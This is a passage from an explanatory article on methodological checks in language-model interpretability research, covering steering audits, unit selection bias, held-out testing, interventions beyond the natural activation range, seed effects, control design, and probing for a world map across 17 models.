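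In the corrected version, the push was a fixed fraction of the activation's length. Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength on some concepts and measured the effect on others. Steering worked at every model size, and the effect rose by 0.31 each time the number of parameters doubled, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which includes both no trend and a moderate one. The researchers estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. The audit therefore undermines the scaling law but does not show that size has no effect.

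The way researchers select units can also determine what they find, as it can when they study grid cells or correlated neurons in a brain. When Wu and colleagues ranked units by how well a straight line fitted their response to numbers, they found only units whose activity rose or fell steadily. When they used a criterion that allowed curves, they also found units with a preferred number in every model. With one method of ranking units by language, units specific to Chinese seemed easy to find and units specific to English mostly did not, but another method reversed the pattern.

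Testing on held-out data reveals some of these errors. In one model, the units that seemed most selective for a concept separated it from other concepts by about six standard deviations. On new examples, the separation dropped to about two, and several concepts did no better than made-up concepts. A researcher who picks the best of thousands of units will always pick some that scored well by chance, even when the network has no noise.

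### Interventions outside the natural range

Interventions are the strongest evidence that a network uses a representation, and they are much easier in a language model than in an animal. In a brain-computer interface experiment, the monkey's brain has to produce the new activity pattern itself, but a researcher can write any pattern into a language model, including patterns that no text would produce. If such a pattern changes the model's behaviour, the change may show only that the model has malfunctioned.

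*Why Steering Works* (2026) builds this problem into its model of steering by assuming that stronger pushes move activations further off their usual manifold and degrade the network's abilities. Wu and colleagues' measurements fit this assumption, since the effect of steering grew with the strength of the push at first, then declined. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related problem with curved representations. Pushing activity in a straight line took the network's predictions far from the intended distribution of numbers, while following the curve kept them much closer.

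A model may also resist small changes to its activations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that natural activations lie in separate basins, regions into which the model's layers draw nearby activations. Artificial activations with similar statistics did not share this geometry. Steering moved activations from one basin to another, and the model switched languages more reliably when the steering strength was adjusted to complete the move than when it was fixed. Steering that is too weak to move an activation out of its basin might therefore have no effect, even if the direction matters.

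*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives an example of checking altered activations against the natural range. The researchers altered activity at one position in the text to find out how Gemma 3 arrives at its stated confidence. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times their length. For pairs of natural activations at the same positions, the middle 90% of values ran from 0.997 to 1.000 for similarity and from 0.90 to 1.11 for length ratio.

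The lengths pass this check, but a similarity "above 0.99" could still be lower than almost any natural value. The paper's control provides better evidence. Interventions at the next position in the text disturbed the activations about as much but had a very different effect on stated confidence. General disruption would probably have affected both positions.

Removing activity can also hide a unit's effect on the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Disabling one unit changes nothing, so each seems irrelevant. Setting either unit to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that both are connected to it. Researchers therefore need to replace activity as well as remove it, and to compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length.

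### Other seeds and later versions

A result from one model may depend on that model's starting weights. Before claiming that language models in general share a mechanism, researchers have to decide what would count as finding the same mechanism in another model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five things that could match between models: what a component does, where it is, when in training it appears, how it interacts with other components, and which region of weight or activation space it occupies.

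Trott tested two of these on attention heads that look back at the previous token, using nine seeds each of four small Pythia models. The heads appeared at very consistent times, after roughly 1,000 training steps in every size and somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their position in the network varied much more. A claim that models develop this kind of head early in training would therefore generalise better than one that the head sits in a particular layer. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which is necessary but not sufficient to establish what they do.

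Random seeds can affect the analysis as well as the model, since two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds can learn different features. A comparison between two versions of a model should therefore also compare two analyses of the same version, run with different seeds. Similarly, studies of representational drift need to compare neural recordings within a day as well as between days.

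Earlier results may still hold after fine-tuning, but they need to be checked, because a probe can keep ranking prompts well while its old threshold produces more false alarms. A sensible re-test runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, so that a difference between prompts is not mistaken for a change in the model. It measures false alarms as well as ranking, and repeats any intervention the original claim relied on.

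### Real signals that strict controls miss

Each additional control reduces the risk of a false discovery but increases the risk of missing a real one. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, used representations from eight language models to predict brain activity in people listening to stories or watching films. Positive predictions were common, but in only 67 of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and measure did the model beat the best of several controls, such as random features and features shifted in time.

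Even a real effect can easily fail a test that requires it to beat the best of several controls. Suppose nine controls carry no information and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the nine will score about 1.5 by chance, so a real effect of that size would beat it only about half the time. Some of Jia's controls were harder to beat because they also contained information about the language, such as features computed from the words in reverse order.

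Jia guarded against this by adding artificial signals to the data and confirming that the analysis could find them. Researchers can do the same with a language model by adding a known direction to its activations. They should vary its strength, because detecting a large signal is little evidence that the test would detect a small one. The test could have missed any effect weaker than the weakest signal it detects.

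Controls can also strengthen a claim. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared 19 language models with brain scans of six people reading 243 sentences. The correlations remained when Parra reduced the brain data to 50 components, so the large number of voxels had not created them. They disappeared for models with a similar design trained on proteins instead of text. The protein models had never encountered English words, so an untrained language model would be a harder test. Earlier work that Parra cites found that untrained models already capture some of the similarity to brains.

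### The checks applied to a map of the world

The claim that language models contain a map of the world is a good test case because a map has two dimensions and its true shape is known. Wu and colleagues prompted each of their 17 models with "The city of" followed by one of 45 city names. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of the name.

The first check is the number of prompts. Activations for 45 cities span at most 44 dimensions, and each probe was trained on only 36 cities. With thousands of units, an unrestricted linear probe could match any 36 sets of coordinates perfectly, including random ones, so its fit to the training cities is not evidence that the network represents location. Finding two directions also doesn't show that the representation is two-dimensional, because the researchers chose the number of directions in advance.

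The probes reached an R² between 0.43 and 0.68 on cities left out of training, so they had learned something that generalises. A harder test would leave out whole continents, because most randomly chosen cities have neighbours in the training set, and a probe that had learned only to recognise countries could place them roughly right. The test should also vary the phrase, since the model may represent a city differently in the middle of a story.

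When Wu and colleagues shuffled the coordinates, R² fell to about zero. They suggest that the map held up so well because decoding involves no intervention and no selection of units. Shuffling tests whether the probe found real information, but not whether the network computed it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* examined the second question in Pythia-160M, using a different set of places. The model's raw word representations already gave an R² of about 0.45 before any layer had processed them. After layers with random weights, R² was still about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network, but much of the map was already present in the place names.

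The result holds in all 17 models, with no obvious advantage for the larger ones. But the study used only 45 cities, and a different selection could shift R² noticeably, so it needs repeating with new cities before anyone ranks the models by R².

The audit did not include an intervention on the map. A researcher could move the activity for Paris along the longitude direction, by no more than the natural difference between two cities, and ask the model what time it is in Paris when it is noon in London. If the model uses the map, its answer should shift, while its answers about the city's language or food should stay the same. Moving the activity the same distance in random directions should not have this effect. If the intervention works, the researcher would need to repeat both it and the probe after fine-tuning.

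Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence supports only the claim that many language models carry information about a city's location that a linear probe can read, and that training adds some of this information to what the city's name already provides. It does not yet show that the models contain a map. The character-counting curve has stronger support because it has already passed a test of this kind.
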